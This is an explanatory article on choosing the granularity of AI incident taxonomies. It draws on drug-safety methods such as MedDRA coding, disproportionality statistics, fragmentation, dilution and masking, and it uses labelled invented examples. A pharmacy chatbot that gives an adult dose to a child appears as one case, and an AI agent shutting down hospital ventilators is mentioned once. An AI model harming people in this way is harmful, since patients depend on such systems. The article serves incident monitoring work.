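# How coarse AI incident taxonomies should be to catch novel failure modes

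## What is an incident taxonomy, and what does its coarseness change?

An AI incident database collects accounts of events in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. Its editors make the accounts searchable by labeling them with an incident taxonomy, a set of categories often arranged in levels from broad to narrow. Some taxonomies sort incidents by the harm, others by the technical cause or the industry. Taxonomies also differ in granularity, ranging from coarse ones with a few broad categories to fine ones with many narrow categories. Granularity matters most for novel failure modes, which are ways of failing that nobody had described when the designers wrote the taxonomy. Reports of these failures end up under labels meant for something else, and how broad those labels are affects whether anyone notices a new problem.

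In an invented incident report, a parent asks a pharmacy chain's chat assistant how much cough syrup to give a four-year-old. The assistant searches the chain's website, opens the page for an adult syrup with almost the same name, and gives the adult dose. The child spends a night in hospital and recovers.

An editor might choose a coarse label such as "physical harm", which records the outcome but groups the report with factory-robot injuries and car crashes and doesn't show that a chatbot was involved. A middling label, "wrong health information from a chatbot", records how the harm reached the child. It also covers chatbots that make up drug interactions, which is a different fault and needs a different repair. The narrowest label, "adult dose given for a child after a product mix-up", records the mechanism, and an engineer could act on it. But a travel assistant that quotes the cancellation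 terms of a similarly named hotel has the same defect, and no editor would file that report under doses.

An incident is an event, and a report is somebody's account of it. One incident can produce twenty reports or none, so the number of reports depends on how much attention incidents get as well as how often they happen. A category is a single label in the taxonomy. In a hierarchy, each narrow category belongs to at least one broader one. A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new problem and justifies investigation but doesn't prove a cause. For example, three product mix-ups in a month might be a signal, even if investigators later find that they came from three unrelated bugs.

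### Recording level and analysis level

The question of how coarse a taxonomy should be usually involves two decisions. One is the recording level, which is how much detail editors use when they label and store a report. The other is the analysis level, which is how much detail someone uses later when counting the stored reports and searching them for patterns.

Merging fine categories is easier than splitting coarse ones. An editor who has recorded product mix-ups, invented interactions and outdated advice separately can combine them into "wrong health information" in a minute. If the editor recorded only the broad category, separating the three requires rereading every report, and it is possible only if the original text survives and contains the detail.

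The main tool in drug safety has this asymmetry built in. Regulators and manufacturers code suspected side effects with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which belongs to ICH, the international council that sets common technical standards for medicines. Before its first release in 1999, Europe, the United States and Japan relied on different vocabularies. ICH's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024) says these vocabularies had terms that weren't specific enough at data entry, offered too few levels for retrieval, and handled syndromes poorly. In MedDRA, a coder picks a term at the narrowest level and the dictionary automatically supplies all the broader ones. The guide adds that coders should not code to the middle levels, which exist for retrieval and presentation.

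### The five levels of MedDRA

The table shows one complaint at each level, from the narrowest to the broadest. The example comes from Oracle's help page *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* and the counts come from ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022).

| Level | Number of terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest Level Term (LLT) | 85,668 | "queasy" |
| Preferred Term (PT) | 25,592 | Nausea |
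| High Level Term (HLT) | 1,737 | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High Level Group Term (HLGT) | 337 | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| System Organ Class (SOC) | 27 | Gastrointestinal disorders |

The two lowest levels keep growing. Version 25.1 added 180 Preferred Terms, so today's totals are somewhat higher. The upper levels hardly change. Version 29.0, released in March 2026, added no SOCs or HLGTs, according to the trade newsletter RegIntelHub, and its only changes to the HLTs were one addition and one merger.

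Many terms at the lowest level differ only in wording. A Lowest Level Term may be a synonym of its Preferred Term ("joint inflammation" for arthritis) or a more detailed version of it ("bruising of face" under contusion). Each belongs to exactly one Preferred Term, so two doctors who describe the same complaint in different words still add to the same count. The Preferred Term represents one medical concept and is the level that matters most in practice. Bousquet, Souvignet and colleagues (2019), in *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms*, describe it as the preferred level for analysis and retrieval, and Australia's regulator, the TGA, uses it to describe events in its public database.

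Above that, the steps between levels get large. With each Preferred Term counted only once, an HLT contains about fifteen of them on average and a SOC nearly 950, but the sizes vary widely. The investigations class, which holds test results, is the primary class for 6,156 Preferred Terms, while the ear disorders class is primary for 102. ICH warns that MedDRA is not a taxonomy in the formal sense, because the same level can be more specific in one part of medicine than in another. Knowing that somebody searched "at HLT level" therefore gives only a rough idea of how coarse the search was.

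A term can also have several parents. Hepatitis B, for example, is both a liver disorder and an infection. ICH's rules count infections first under the infection class, which prevents double counting in overall totals, but a search of the liver class also finds the hepatitis reports. In version 25.1, the 25,592 Preferred Terms occupied 37,468 places under High Level Terms (HLTs), so a search of one HLT covers about 22 Preferred Terms on average. An AI taxonomy could likewise file the cough syrup report under both physical harm and false information.

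Even when terms can have multiple parents, some related terms remain apart. Bousquet and colleagues point out that a coder may record a doctor's report of acute kidney failure as "renal impairment", "blood creatinine abnormal" or "dialysis". These are a disorder, a test result and a procedure. MedDRA lists terms from its test-result and procedure classes only in those classes, so no level of the hierarchy brings the three together without including many unrelated terms. For such cases, the dictionary's maintainers publish Standardised MedDRA Queries (SMQs), which are lists of Preferred Terms from different branches that relate to one medical condition. A grouping is any set of Preferred Terms that analysts count together, whether in an SMQ or at a higher level of the hierarchy.

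When records are finely coded, researchers can choose the level of analysis that suits their purpose. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* drew on 3.1 million records from the UK's voluntary reporting scheme but worked only at SOC level, on the grounds that under-reporting and inconsistent data could distort finer results. It also left out six of the 27 classes, such as social circumstances and product issues, as irrelevant to how drugs act. *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population* found American vaccine reports too scattered at PT level and grouped them into HLTs. Neither team altered the stored reports, so other researchers can still analyse them by Preferred Term. *MLG Webinar Slides* (2025), from CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, likewise notes that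 the many near-identical Preferred Terms help with precise coding but can make a product label harder to understand unless somebody groups them.

Fine-grained recording can force a coder to decide something the report leaves open. A presentation from the EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, describes how an earlier version of MedDRA made coders distinguish medication errors from "product use issues". It classed "drug administered to patient of inappropriate age" as a product use issue, though the term could represent an error, misuse or a doctor's deliberate off-label prescription. Software can also introduce false precision. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) cautions that when a program assigns the nearest available Preferred Term in place of a true equivalent, overall accuracy figures may not reveal the ambiguity. Fine-grained recording should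 therefore go only as far as the report supports, with the original text kept beside the code.

### Four kinds of novelty

A report can be new in at least four ways, and a category scheme that exposes one of them may hide another.

The plainest is a new harm for which the scheme has no term. MedDRA version 23.0 came out on 1 March 2020 with no term for COVID-19. The dictionary's maintenance organisation issued a special release with 68 new terms on 19 April, according to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* by O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), who all work there. Normally, a user who lacks a term files a change request and waits for one of two releases a year. For version 25.1 the organisation processed 1,083 requests of all kinds and approved 871. This process starts when a coder looks for a term, finds none that fits, and complains. A coarse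 scheme removes the reason to complain, because a new harm still fits one of its broad classes. A coder with only MedDRA's 27 broadest classes could have filed COVID-19 under "infections and infestations".

Coders have no trouble classifying a familiar harm with a new cause, even in a fine scheme. If a new drug damages kidneys, the right terms for kidney damage already exist and coders will use them correctly. Analysts can see that the pairing of drug and harm is new only because a drug report names the suspected product separately from the event. Splitting the harm categories more finely would not help a database that stored no causes. In the cough syrup case, a taxonomy of harms alone would record the overdose accurately but miss the product mix-up. AI taxonomies differ in how much they focus on causes. Of the three on the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, one centres on harms,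 another on the technology and how it failed, and a third combines risk domains with who or what caused the risk, when, and whether on purpose. For AI, naming the product may also not be enough, since many products can use the same flawed technique.

Some new failure modes are combinations of familiar elements. Blood clots and low platelet counts are both old categories in medicine, but after some COVID-19 vaccines they appeared together, which was strange because a shortage of platelets normally goes with bleeding. O'Hare and colleagues note that analysts used an existing SMQ for clotting events to find and assess cases of this syndrome. A scheme that allows one label per report would have dropped one of the two conditions from each record. Allowing several labels preserves both, but an analyst who counts each label separately will still miss the combination. The AI equivalent might be an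 assistant that misreads web pages and also has permission to spend money, both of which are familiar on their own.

The last kind is a familiar failure that suddenly becomes common. It isn't strictly a novel failure mode, but a software update that revives an old fault in a million devices calls for the same quick response, and users of a database would expect to hear about it. A label on a single incident cannot show a surge, however fine the label is. ICH excludes words such as "rare" and "frequent" from MedDRA because they describe populations, not individual patients. The same reasoning applies to AI incidents, because frequency is a property of a set of reports. To see a surge, analysts need dates, a usual rate to compare with, and enough reports in each category for a rise to stand out from chance. The need for enough reports favours broader categories than the search for a new harm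 does.

### Why drug safety is a useful source of evidence

Like the keepers of an AI incident database, drug regulators look for unforeseen harms in reports that have gaps and inconsistencies because people submit them voluntarily. Regulators have done this for decades, with millions of reports and a shared dictionary that lets anyone repeat a search at a different level of detail.

Researchers in this field have tested their methods by scoring each one's hits and misses against a reference list of drugs and events. Compiling such a list is laborious, and the work continues. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* describes using a large language model to extract side effects from European product information and then matching them to MedDRA terms. With a reference list, a researcher can run one method on the same reports at two levels of coarseness and count what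 each level finds.

Exact figures from drug studies may not apply to AI incidents, because an AI product may change overnight while a tablet stays chemically the same from year to year, and because MedDRA's terms rest on diagnoses that doctors agreed on long before the dictionary existed. The subject matters much less to how narrow categories split up related reports and how broad ones hide them among unrelated reports.

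## Why can categories be too fine as well as too coarse?

To find a new failure in stored reports, an analyst has to distinguish it from routine complaints. Very narrow categories scatter reports of the failure so that no single count looks unusual, a problem known as fragmentation. Dilution occurs when categories are so broad that these reports make no visible difference among the many unrelated ones. Both problems follow from the arithmetic of disproportionality analysis, the standard drug-safety method for finding events reported more often with one product than expected from reports on all products.

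### Observed and expected counts

The analyst asks whether each report concerns the product and whether it concerns the event. In *Bayesian dynamic borrowing considering semantic similarity between outcomes for disproportionality analysis*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) arrange the answers in a two-by-two table. In the table below, the product is an AI system called X and the event is one category of a taxonomy. The figures are invented, as are all later figures about system X.

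| | In the category | Not in the category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About system X | 14 | 486 | 500 |
| About other systems | 38 | 9,462 | 9,500 |
| Total | 52 | 9,948 | 10,000 |

The observed count, O, is 14. The expected count, E, is the number of reports X would have in the category if its share there matched its share of the whole database:

E = (product total × event total) / all reports

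X accounts for 5 percent of all reports, so its expected count is 5 percent of 52, or 2.6. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many people use the system. It also adjusts for products that attract many reports of every kind, because their expected counts rise in every category.

The information component (IC) puts the two counts on a scale. Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, defines it as the base-2 logarithm of how often a drug and an event appear together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. In practice analysts add a half to each count:

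IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means that the number of reports matches expectation, 1 means roughly twice as many as expected, and 2 means roughly four times as many. Adding 0.5 to the observed and expected counts matters when they are small. If 0.01 reports are expected and one arrives, the raw ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 6.6, which looks dramatic for a single report. With 0.5 added to both counts, the IC is 1.6. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* explains that using 0.5 in a closely related measure is enough to keep one or two reports from standing out.

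Even then the IC is only an estimate, so analysts look at the lower end of its 95 percent interval. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, calculate it with a common approximation:

Lower bound = IC − 3.3 / (O + 0.5)^(1/2) − 2 / (O + 0.5)^(3/2)

Analysts flag a product-event pair when the bound exceeds zero. For system X, the IC is 2.2 and the deductions total 0.9, so the bound is about 1.3 and they would flag the pair. A flag isn't a signal until someone has read the reports and judged the link new and likely enough to deserve checking. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) separate this judgment from the numerical result in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*.

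The deductions depend only on O and are largest when O is small. With two reports they add up to 2.6, but the IC cannot exceed 2.3 even if the expected count is almost zero. A category therefore needs at least three reports to produce a flag, and with exactly three, the expected count must be below about a third.

Counts that small are normal in finely coded data. When Norén wrote, the World Health Organization's drug-safety database held more than 3 million reports, but its 15,000 drug substances and 2,000 reaction terms made about 30 million possible pairs. Around 600,000 of these pairs had occurred at least once, with a median count of 2, and only 15 percent of those had more than ten reports. At least half of the recorded pairs therefore had too few reports for the formula above to detect a connection, however strong.

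### One failure at three levels

Suppose 12 of the 500 reports about system X come from a new failure, the kind of product mix-up that caused the cough syrup overdose. At the taxonomy's middle level, these reports fall under "wrong health information from a chatbot", the category in the two-by-two table. That category also contains 2 other reports about X and 38 about other systems.

The level below splits the same 52 reports among seven narrow codes, such as wrong doses, wrong age limits and wrong ingredients. A mix-up between two medicines can produce any of these errors. If the reports about X are spread evenly, each code holds two of them. The level above, "physical harm", holds 2,115 reports, 115 of them about X.

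| Category | O | Event total | E | IC | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of seven narrow codes | 2 | 7.4 on average | 0.37 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| Middle category | 14 | 52 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Broad category | 115 | 2,115 | 105.75 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Only the middle category produces a flag. The exact limits are −1.1, 1.4 and −0.2, so the approximation does not explain the other two results. These limits come from a gamma distribution, the same method that vigicaen's *ic_tail* (2025), a function for the statistical language R, uses.

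The two misses have different causes. The narrow codes have the same raw ratio of observed to expected reports as the middle category, 5.4, but two reports are too few to rule out coincidence. The broad category has plenty of reports, but only 9 percent more than expected.

More data would fix the fragmentation much sooner than the dilution. If every number in the example doubled, each narrow code would hold four reports about X and the bound would rise just above zero. For the broad category's bound to rise above zero, the database would have to be about seven times as large. Even then an analyst would have little reason to trust a 9 percent excess. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) points out that the interval accounts for random variation but not systematic bias. If X's users are slightly more likely than other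 people to complain about injuries, that alone could explain the excess.

### When a broader grouping helps

Let T be the total number of reports in a category, s the number that come from the new failure, and p the product's share of the database. The product's expected count in the category is pT, and chance variation in that count is about √(pT). The failure adds about s(1 − p) reports above the expected count. Since p is the same whichever category the analyst picks, the failure stands out roughly in proportion to s/√T.

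Moving to a broader category therefore helps if the number of reports of the failure grows faster than the square root of the category's size. Doubling the size helps if it brings in at least 41 percent more of these reports. In the example, moving from a narrow code to the middle category multiplies both the total and the new failure's reports by seven, which is a large gain. Moving up to "physical harm" multiplies the total by 41 but adds no reports of the failure. The rule becomes unreliable when counts are as low as two or three, because the halves and deductions in the formula then strongly affect the result.

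No failure could show up at either extreme. With a single category for the entire database, system X's observed and expected counts are both 500. With a separate category for each report, every observed count is one.

Between those extremes, the best level depends on how the reports are distributed across codes. If all 12 mix-ups had produced wrong doses, they would share one narrow code with perhaps six other reports. The bound for that code would be 2.2, well above the middle category's, so merging the codes would weaken the finding. If the 14 reports about X were spread evenly over four codes, the fullest code would still just pass the threshold, but over five codes none would. With broader categories, the 12 reports could still be detected among 400 reports but not among 500. An analyst who had these figures could choose a good level, but they aren't available before the failure is discovered.

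Drug safety has real cases of categories that were too fine and too coarse. Fusaroli and colleagues looked up tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukemia that can weaken the immune system, in the WHO database, which held almost 40 million usable reports by the end of 2024. The Preferred Term "respiratory tract infection" had 3 reports where they expected 2, which is not unusual. But doctors had mostly reported specific diagnoses, such as pneumonia (57 reports) and sinusitis (28). One level up, related respiratory infections had 109 reports against 83 expected, enough for a flag. The whole class of infections had 659 reports against 304 expected. The broadest level worked best here because a weakened immune system lets in infections of every kind, so nearly every code the analysts added included more infections linked to the drug.

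The same study found the opposite pattern for efalizumab, a psoriasis drug. A broad group of nerve disorders had 23 reports with 16 expected, too small a difference to stand out. Two specific diagnoses within the group did stand out. Demyelinating polyneuropathy had 10 reports with 2 expected, and Guillain-Barré syndrome had 3 with 0.1 expected. The Preferred Term "neuropathy peripheral" had only 1 report with 9 expected. That term is on the same MedDRA level as the two diagnoses but is much vaguer, so an analyst who checked only that term would have missed the problem despite choosing the right level.

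Dilution can hide quite large numbers. Xu and colleagues searched the US drug regulator's database, which also holds reports from other countries, for atropine eye drops and found 112 reports in the class of infections, about as many as expected. Of these, 74 were cases of endophthalmitis, a dangerous inflammation inside the eye. The reporting odds ratio for that term, an alternative to the IC with a neutral value of 1, was about 129. Atropine may not be the cause, since doctors give it to people whose eyes are already inflamed, but a search by class would have missed the association. Tachycardia (a racing heart), an established effect of the drug, had 12 reports and a ratio of 4.8, while the ratio for heart disorders as a whole was 1.02.

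Fragmentation is most likely when the person filing a report cannot tell the codes apart. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) counts two terms as synonyms if someone reporting on one patient, without a specialist's opinion, might not know which to use. Combining such terms brings together reports of the same problem and adds few unrelated ones. If an AI taxonomy separated "reasoning error" from "retrieval error", most members of the public would probably not know which to choose, because they see only a wrong answer. However, moving up a level will not always join such terms, since they can be in distant branches, as the codes for kidney failure are.

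### More categories, more false alarms

Each added category is another chance for a false flag. If a product and an event are unrelated, the lower end of a 95 percent interval will still be above zero up to about 2.5 percent of the time. Testing one product against MedDRA's 27 broadest classes would therefore produce fewer than one false flag on average, while testing it against all 25,592 Preferred Terms in version 25.1 could produce as many as 640.

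The real number is much lower, because most terms have too few reports with any one product to pass the threshold. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes the formula miss failures whose reports are split across several codes. In the example of system X, the seven narrow codes together raise fewer false alarms than the middle category they divide. Chance alone would flag the middle category about four times in a thousand, and any one narrow code about three times in ten thousand.

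The protection weakens as a database grows. Once narrow codes hold dozens or hundreds of reports each, the error rate of every test moves closer to its nominal level, and running more tests starts to produce noticeably more false positives. Fusaroli and colleagues stress that the halves in the formula reduce false positives but don't control the error rate over a whole search. They suggest a stricter interval, such as 99 percent, for analysts who run many versions of the same search, though it may miss weaker signals. Statisticians have also devised corrections for tests arranged in a hierarchy.

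The atropine study shows how much work finer categories can add. Xu and colleagues had one flag at the level of broad classes, for eye disorders, but 83 at the level of Preferred Terms, spread over 16 classes. They then had to assess each of the 83 for number of reports, strength, deaths, medical importance and supporting evidence, and ranked 68 as weak priorities, 15 as moderate and none as strong. A weak priority isn't necessarily a false alarm, since tachycardia was among the 68.

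The main drawback of a fine-grained search is the effort of reviewing its flags. The European Medicines Agency warns that low thresholds can produce an unmanageable number of flags and leave fewer people to assess the true ones. Norén makes the same point about false leads, each of which may take time away from a real problem. He still considers missed problems the worse error, because they never reach a human reviewer. The number of categories a database can practically search therefore depends partly on how many flags its staff can read in a month.

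### How a known problem can hide a new one

Dilution comes from unrelated reports about many products, but a single well-known problem can have a similar effect, which analysts call masking. Suppose another system, Y, is known for giving wrong health information, and the middle category receives 150 complaints about it. The reports about system X haven't changed, but the category's total rises from 52 to 202, and X's expected count rises from 2.6 to about 10. The lower bound falls from 1.3 to −0.4, so X is no longer flagged.

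Something close to this happened with venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Statins are a recognized cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43 percent of reports of it in the WHO database. Fusaroli and colleagues found that venlafaxine stood out only from 2010 in an ordinary analysis, but as early as 2003 when they removed the statin cases of rhabdomyolysis, so masking had delayed the signal by seven years. Without the statin cases, the 2003 figures were 14 reports against 6 expected. With them, the figures were 15 against 23, which looks like fewer cases than normal.

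*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measures how strong the effect can be. Osteonecrosis is the death of bone tissue, and a few groups of drugs dominate the reports of it. The study used 34 other drugs as negative controls. These drugs are not believed to be linked to the condition, so their reporting odds ratios should have been close to 1. Their median was 0.16, which means a drug outside the dominant groups would have needed about six times its normal reporting to look average. Reports on drugs that slow bone loss and on HIV drugs that were the subject of lawsuits made up 58 percent of the cases. Removing them raised the median to 0.38, and removing reports on steroids as well raised it to 0.44.

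Such severe masking may be rare. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general observation that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. This is less reassuring for a young AI incident database with a few thousand reports, because one scandal can supply most of a category and a novel failure by definition has few reports.

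Finer categories help against masking only if the known problem and the new one get different codes. A narrower code for product mix-ups would separate complaints about system Y from those about X if Y mostly invents its answers. But venlafaxine's problem arose within a single Preferred Term, and Fusaroli and colleagues solved it by removing reports on other products.

A product can also mask its own failures, and changing the event categories won't prevent that. If 1,500 people complained about system X's billing, their reports would fall in another category but still raise X's product total to 2,000. The expected count for wrong health information would rise to 9, and the failure would again go unflagged. Because a product's observed count in a category can never exceed the category's total, the ratio of observed to expected reports is at most one divided by the product's share of the database.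 That limit is 20 for a product with 5 percent of all reports, but only 2 for a chatbot with half of them. Under the formula, flagging a failure that occurs only with that chatbot would take 13 reports, compared with 3 for system X. Norén noticed this weakness and suggests that an odds ratio may suit such cases better, because it compares the product only with other products.

A large number of reports about an unrelated product and event can cause the opposite distortion. They enlarge the database without adding to either total, which lowers the expected count and makes an ordinary number of reports look suspicious.

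### Reports that need no count

The formulas treat all reports as independent and equally informative, which is not always true. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, for the cancer drug docetaxel, compared with an expected 101. Of these reports, 95 percent listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss and emotional distress, a combination that appeared in only six other reports in the database. They probably came from a single court case. Without the reports that fit this pattern, the count was 67, below the expected 97. Repeated news stories about one AI accident would inflate a count in the same way.

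A few good reports, however, can justify an investigation that the statistics don't support. By the end of 2024, the asthma drug montelukast had 31 reports of photosensitivity, an abnormal reaction to light, which was fewer than the 37 that Fusaroli and colleagues expected. But the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains the WHO database, had identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases. The cases came from eight countries, and montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of the cases. Four patients recovered after stopping the drug, and the reaction came back in two of them when they took it again. That sequence was in the details of the reports, and no choice of category would have revealed it.

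Some events are so serious that one report is enough to warrant review. If a report described an AI agent shutting down a hospital's ventilators, it would be indefensible to wait for two more to satisfy a formula. The European Medicines Agency recommends keeping a list of designated medical events, which covers conditions that medicines usually cause and others too serious to miss. Assessors review these first, regardless of the statistics. A list can include only events that somebody has already thought of, so the agency also suggests highlighting every new report of a death. It admits that this filter is imprecise and may raise many false alarms, because seriously ill people often die of their illness rather than the medicine.

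## What happened when drug-safety researchers compared broad and narrow codes?

In theory, either broad or narrow codes could reveal a new side effect first, depending on how coders label the reports. So several teams have searched real data at two or more levels of coding and checked the results against side effects that later evidence supported. In one comparison, a larger share of the flags from broader codes were well supported. In another, broader codes flagged side effects barely sooner than narrow ones. In a third, which used medical articles instead of reports, the best level varied by side effect.

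### The move to a larger vocabulary

The question became practical when drug-safety databases began moving from an older vocabulary, the World Health Organization's Adverse Reaction Terminology (WHO-ART), to MedDRA. In 2002, Elliot Brown discussed the likely effect on signal detection. Alecu, Bousquet and Jaulent warn in *A case report* (2008) that fragmentation is more likely when a vocabulary gains precise terms without enough links between them.

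WHO-ART had about 1,900 terms in 2004, while MedDRA had 25,592 Preferred Terms in 2022. MedDRA's editors kept a list of 346 terms for bleeding, only 55 of which also existed in WHO-ART. If 110 reports of bleeding were spread evenly, each of 55 terms would get two reports, but more than two-thirds of 346 terms would get none. Real reports cluster on a few common terms, so the larger vocabulary would spread them less thinly than this.

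WHO-ART gave analysts little choice of level at which to group terms. Fewer than a third of its Preferred Terms belonged to a High Level Term, and the rest sat directly under one of 32 organ classes. A High Level Term held 4 terms on average and an organ class 58, with no level in between. MedDRA has two intermediate levels that cover every term, so switching from WHO-ART to MedDRA made recording finer and gave analysts more ways to group the terms.

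Alecu and colleagues tried to build missing groups automatically. They linked WHO-ART to SNOMED CT, a much larger clinical vocabulary that also records where in the body a disease occurs and what kind of damage it does. Their program found none of the 55 bleeding terms when it used only synonyms and broader-narrower links, but found 46 when it could also use the type of damage. Of the other nine, three had no counterpart in SNOMED CT and six had no recorded link to bleeding. A useful group may therefore depend on facts that a simple hierarchy doesn't store.

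### More well-supported flags, but few earlier ones

Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009) measured detection, which none of the work above did. Their paper, *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, covers 26 drugs and uses reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected from 2001 to 2005. They searched the reports by Preferred Term, High Level Term and Standardised MedDRA Query (SMQ), and applied three disproportionality formulas at each level. They then checked the flags against a reference database of documented links between these drugs and adverse events.

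The team's main measure was the percentage of flags they called "unlabeled supported", meaning that the US prescribing information had not mentioned the event when the drug was approved, but some published evidence linked it to the drug. With all three formulas, this percentage was lowest for Preferred Terms, higher for High Level Terms and highest for SMQs. The simplest formula, the proportional reporting ratio, gave a lower percentage than the other two at every level, but the team found no sign that the best level depended on the formula.

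This is good evidence for grouping, but a percentage doesn't show how many side effects a search found. A search with 10 flags, 5 of them supported, has a better percentage than one with 100 flags and 40 supported, yet it finds far fewer. The scoring may also favor groupings, because a group covers many terms and evidence about any one of them might count as support for the whole group. And because editors create SMQs as the need arises, many probably concern conditions that regulators already worry about and researchers have already studied.

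Pearson and colleagues also point out that a flag for a grouping is medically vaguer than a flag for a Preferred Term, so the analyst has to go through the terms in the grouping to find out what happened to patients.

PROTECT, a European research programme that ran from 2009 to 2015, tested whether MedDRA's standard groupings would have produced a statistical flag for historical safety signals sooner than single terms. Hill, Hopstadius, Lerch and Norén published the work in 2012. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) reports no overall benefit from using High Level Terms or SMQs. Grouping only terms with closely related clinical meanings produced some flags earlier, but the gain was relatively minor, and the report recommends more research on it.

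In *How to interact with medical terminologies?* (2020), the French researchers Marcilly, Douze and colleagues mention separate tests with a similar result. Grouping terms increased the number of signals but did not necessarily reveal them earlier. The researchers suspect that their groups contained too many terms and that smaller ones would do better, but they had not yet tested this. Their hypothesis fits PROTECT's finding that signals appeared earlier only when the grouped terms were closely related.

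Their heart attack example shows how a group taken from a standard MedDRA level can be both too broad and too narrow. The High Level Group Term for coronary artery disorders contains "myocardial infarction", the medical name for a heart attack, but also "chest discomfort", which has many other causes. It leaves out "troponin T increased", a blood result that points to heart damage.

PROTECT also produced OntoADR, a resource that describes Preferred Terms by features such as the affected organ and the type of damage. An analyst can use it to group terms for a particular question, such as all those for inflammation of the digestive tract. But Marcilly and colleagues report that only 67 percent of Preferred Terms had any such defining link to SNOMED CT. A group built automatically could miss relevant terms among the remaining third, and newly added terms seem especially likely to lack a full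 description.

### Groups of equal breadth

MedDRA is not the only vocabulary with terms of very different breadth on the same level. In Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the vocabulary that librarians use to index medical articles, "tennis elbow" and "bone diseases" are both on the second level. Winnenburg and Shah, in *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* (2016), therefore grouped terms by how often they occur. Their measure is information content, which is unrelated to the information component despite the similar name:

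information content = −log₂(share of articles indexed with the term or a narrower one)

Rare, specific terms score high. "Acute kidney injury" scores 9.34, which means it applies to about one article in 650. "Kidney diseases" scores 5.73, or one in 53, and "urologic diseases" scores 5.16, or one in 36. The researchers could collect terms of similar breadth from different levels of the hierarchy by choosing a range of scores.

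They took 105,354 pairs of drugs and adverse events from the index terms of about 360,000 articles. For each drug, they tested whether its articles carried an event term more often than expected from the whole MEDLINE index, correcting for terms that usually appear together. They then scored the results for four outcomes: heart attack, acute kidney injury, acute liver injury and bleeding in the digestive tract. The reference set had 159 drug-outcome pairs classed as true and 215 classed as false. The table gives the results at their strictest threshold.

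| Event terms used | Number of terms | True pairs flagged (of 159) | False pairs flagged (of 215) | Share of flags that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (score 7–10) | 607 | 113 | 10 | 92% |
| Middle (4.5–7) | 156 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Broad (1–5.5) | 99 | 104 | 37 | 74% |
| Second level of MeSH | 297 | 102 | 17 | 86% |

The narrow terms did best overall. The broad terms found slightly more true pairs than the middle ones but flagged nearly four times as many false ones. This is partly because the broad setting classes both liver injury and digestive bleeding as "digestive system diseases", so a drug that harms only the liver also gets a flag for bleeding.

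However, the best level differed between outcomes. When the researchers compared the methods across all possible thresholds, the middle terms were best for kidney injury and heart attack, while the narrow terms were best for liver injury and bleeding. The best level also depended on the formula. The second level of MeSH did better than the narrow terms with the proportional reporting ratio, whereas Pearson and colleagues had found no such dependence. Four well-known outcomes are too few to settle the disagreement. Winnenburg and Shah also used this reference set to choose their preferred settings, so their best scores probably overstate the method's performance somewhat.

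Making terms equally broad also removed some events from the analysis, which matters when looking for unusual ones. The narrow setting dropped 629 of the 3,057 original event terms because neither they nor any broader term above them had a score in the chosen range. In the researchers' example, with a range of 4 to 7.5, "demyelinating diseases" is too specific and its only parent, "nervous system diseases", is too general, so the event is lost. Only 19 of 1,609 drugs lost all their events at the narrow setting, but somebody looking for one particular new problem could still miss it.

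### Why the results can all be true

These studies measured different things. The European Medicines Agency lists three measures of a detection system. Sensitivity is the share of real adverse reactions that the system flags. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that correspond to real reactions. The third is the time until the first flag, which can be counted, for example, from the day a drug goes on sale.

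Suppose a drug has ten real side effects. A search by narrow codes raises 30 flags, 6 of them for real side effects. A search by broad codes raises 20 flags and finds the same 6. Precision rises from 20 to 30 percent, while sensitivity stays at 60 percent. The broad codes group scattered reports of two side effects and flag them six months earlier. They also mix unrelated reports in with those of two others, which delays those flags by six months. The flags for the last two come at the same time as before. A researcher who measured precision would recommend the broad codes, but one who measured average time to detection would see no difference.

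Sensitivity and precision can also move in opposite directions in real data. In *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026) studied US reports from 2015 to 2019 on 69 newly approved drugs. An ordinary analysis of single Preferred Terms found 50.1 percent of the reference reactions, with a precision of 16.1 percent. Another version kept the terms separate but used borrowing, so that each term's score also drew on other terms in the same High Level Group Term. Sensitivity rose to 55.7 percent and precision fell to 13.9 percent.

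This seems to contradict Pearson and colleagues, who got a larger share of supported flags from broader groupings, but the level of a search can change which flags count as correct. Pearson's flags applied to whole groups. With borrowing, each flag still applies to a single term, so a flag for the wrong term in the right group may count as an error.

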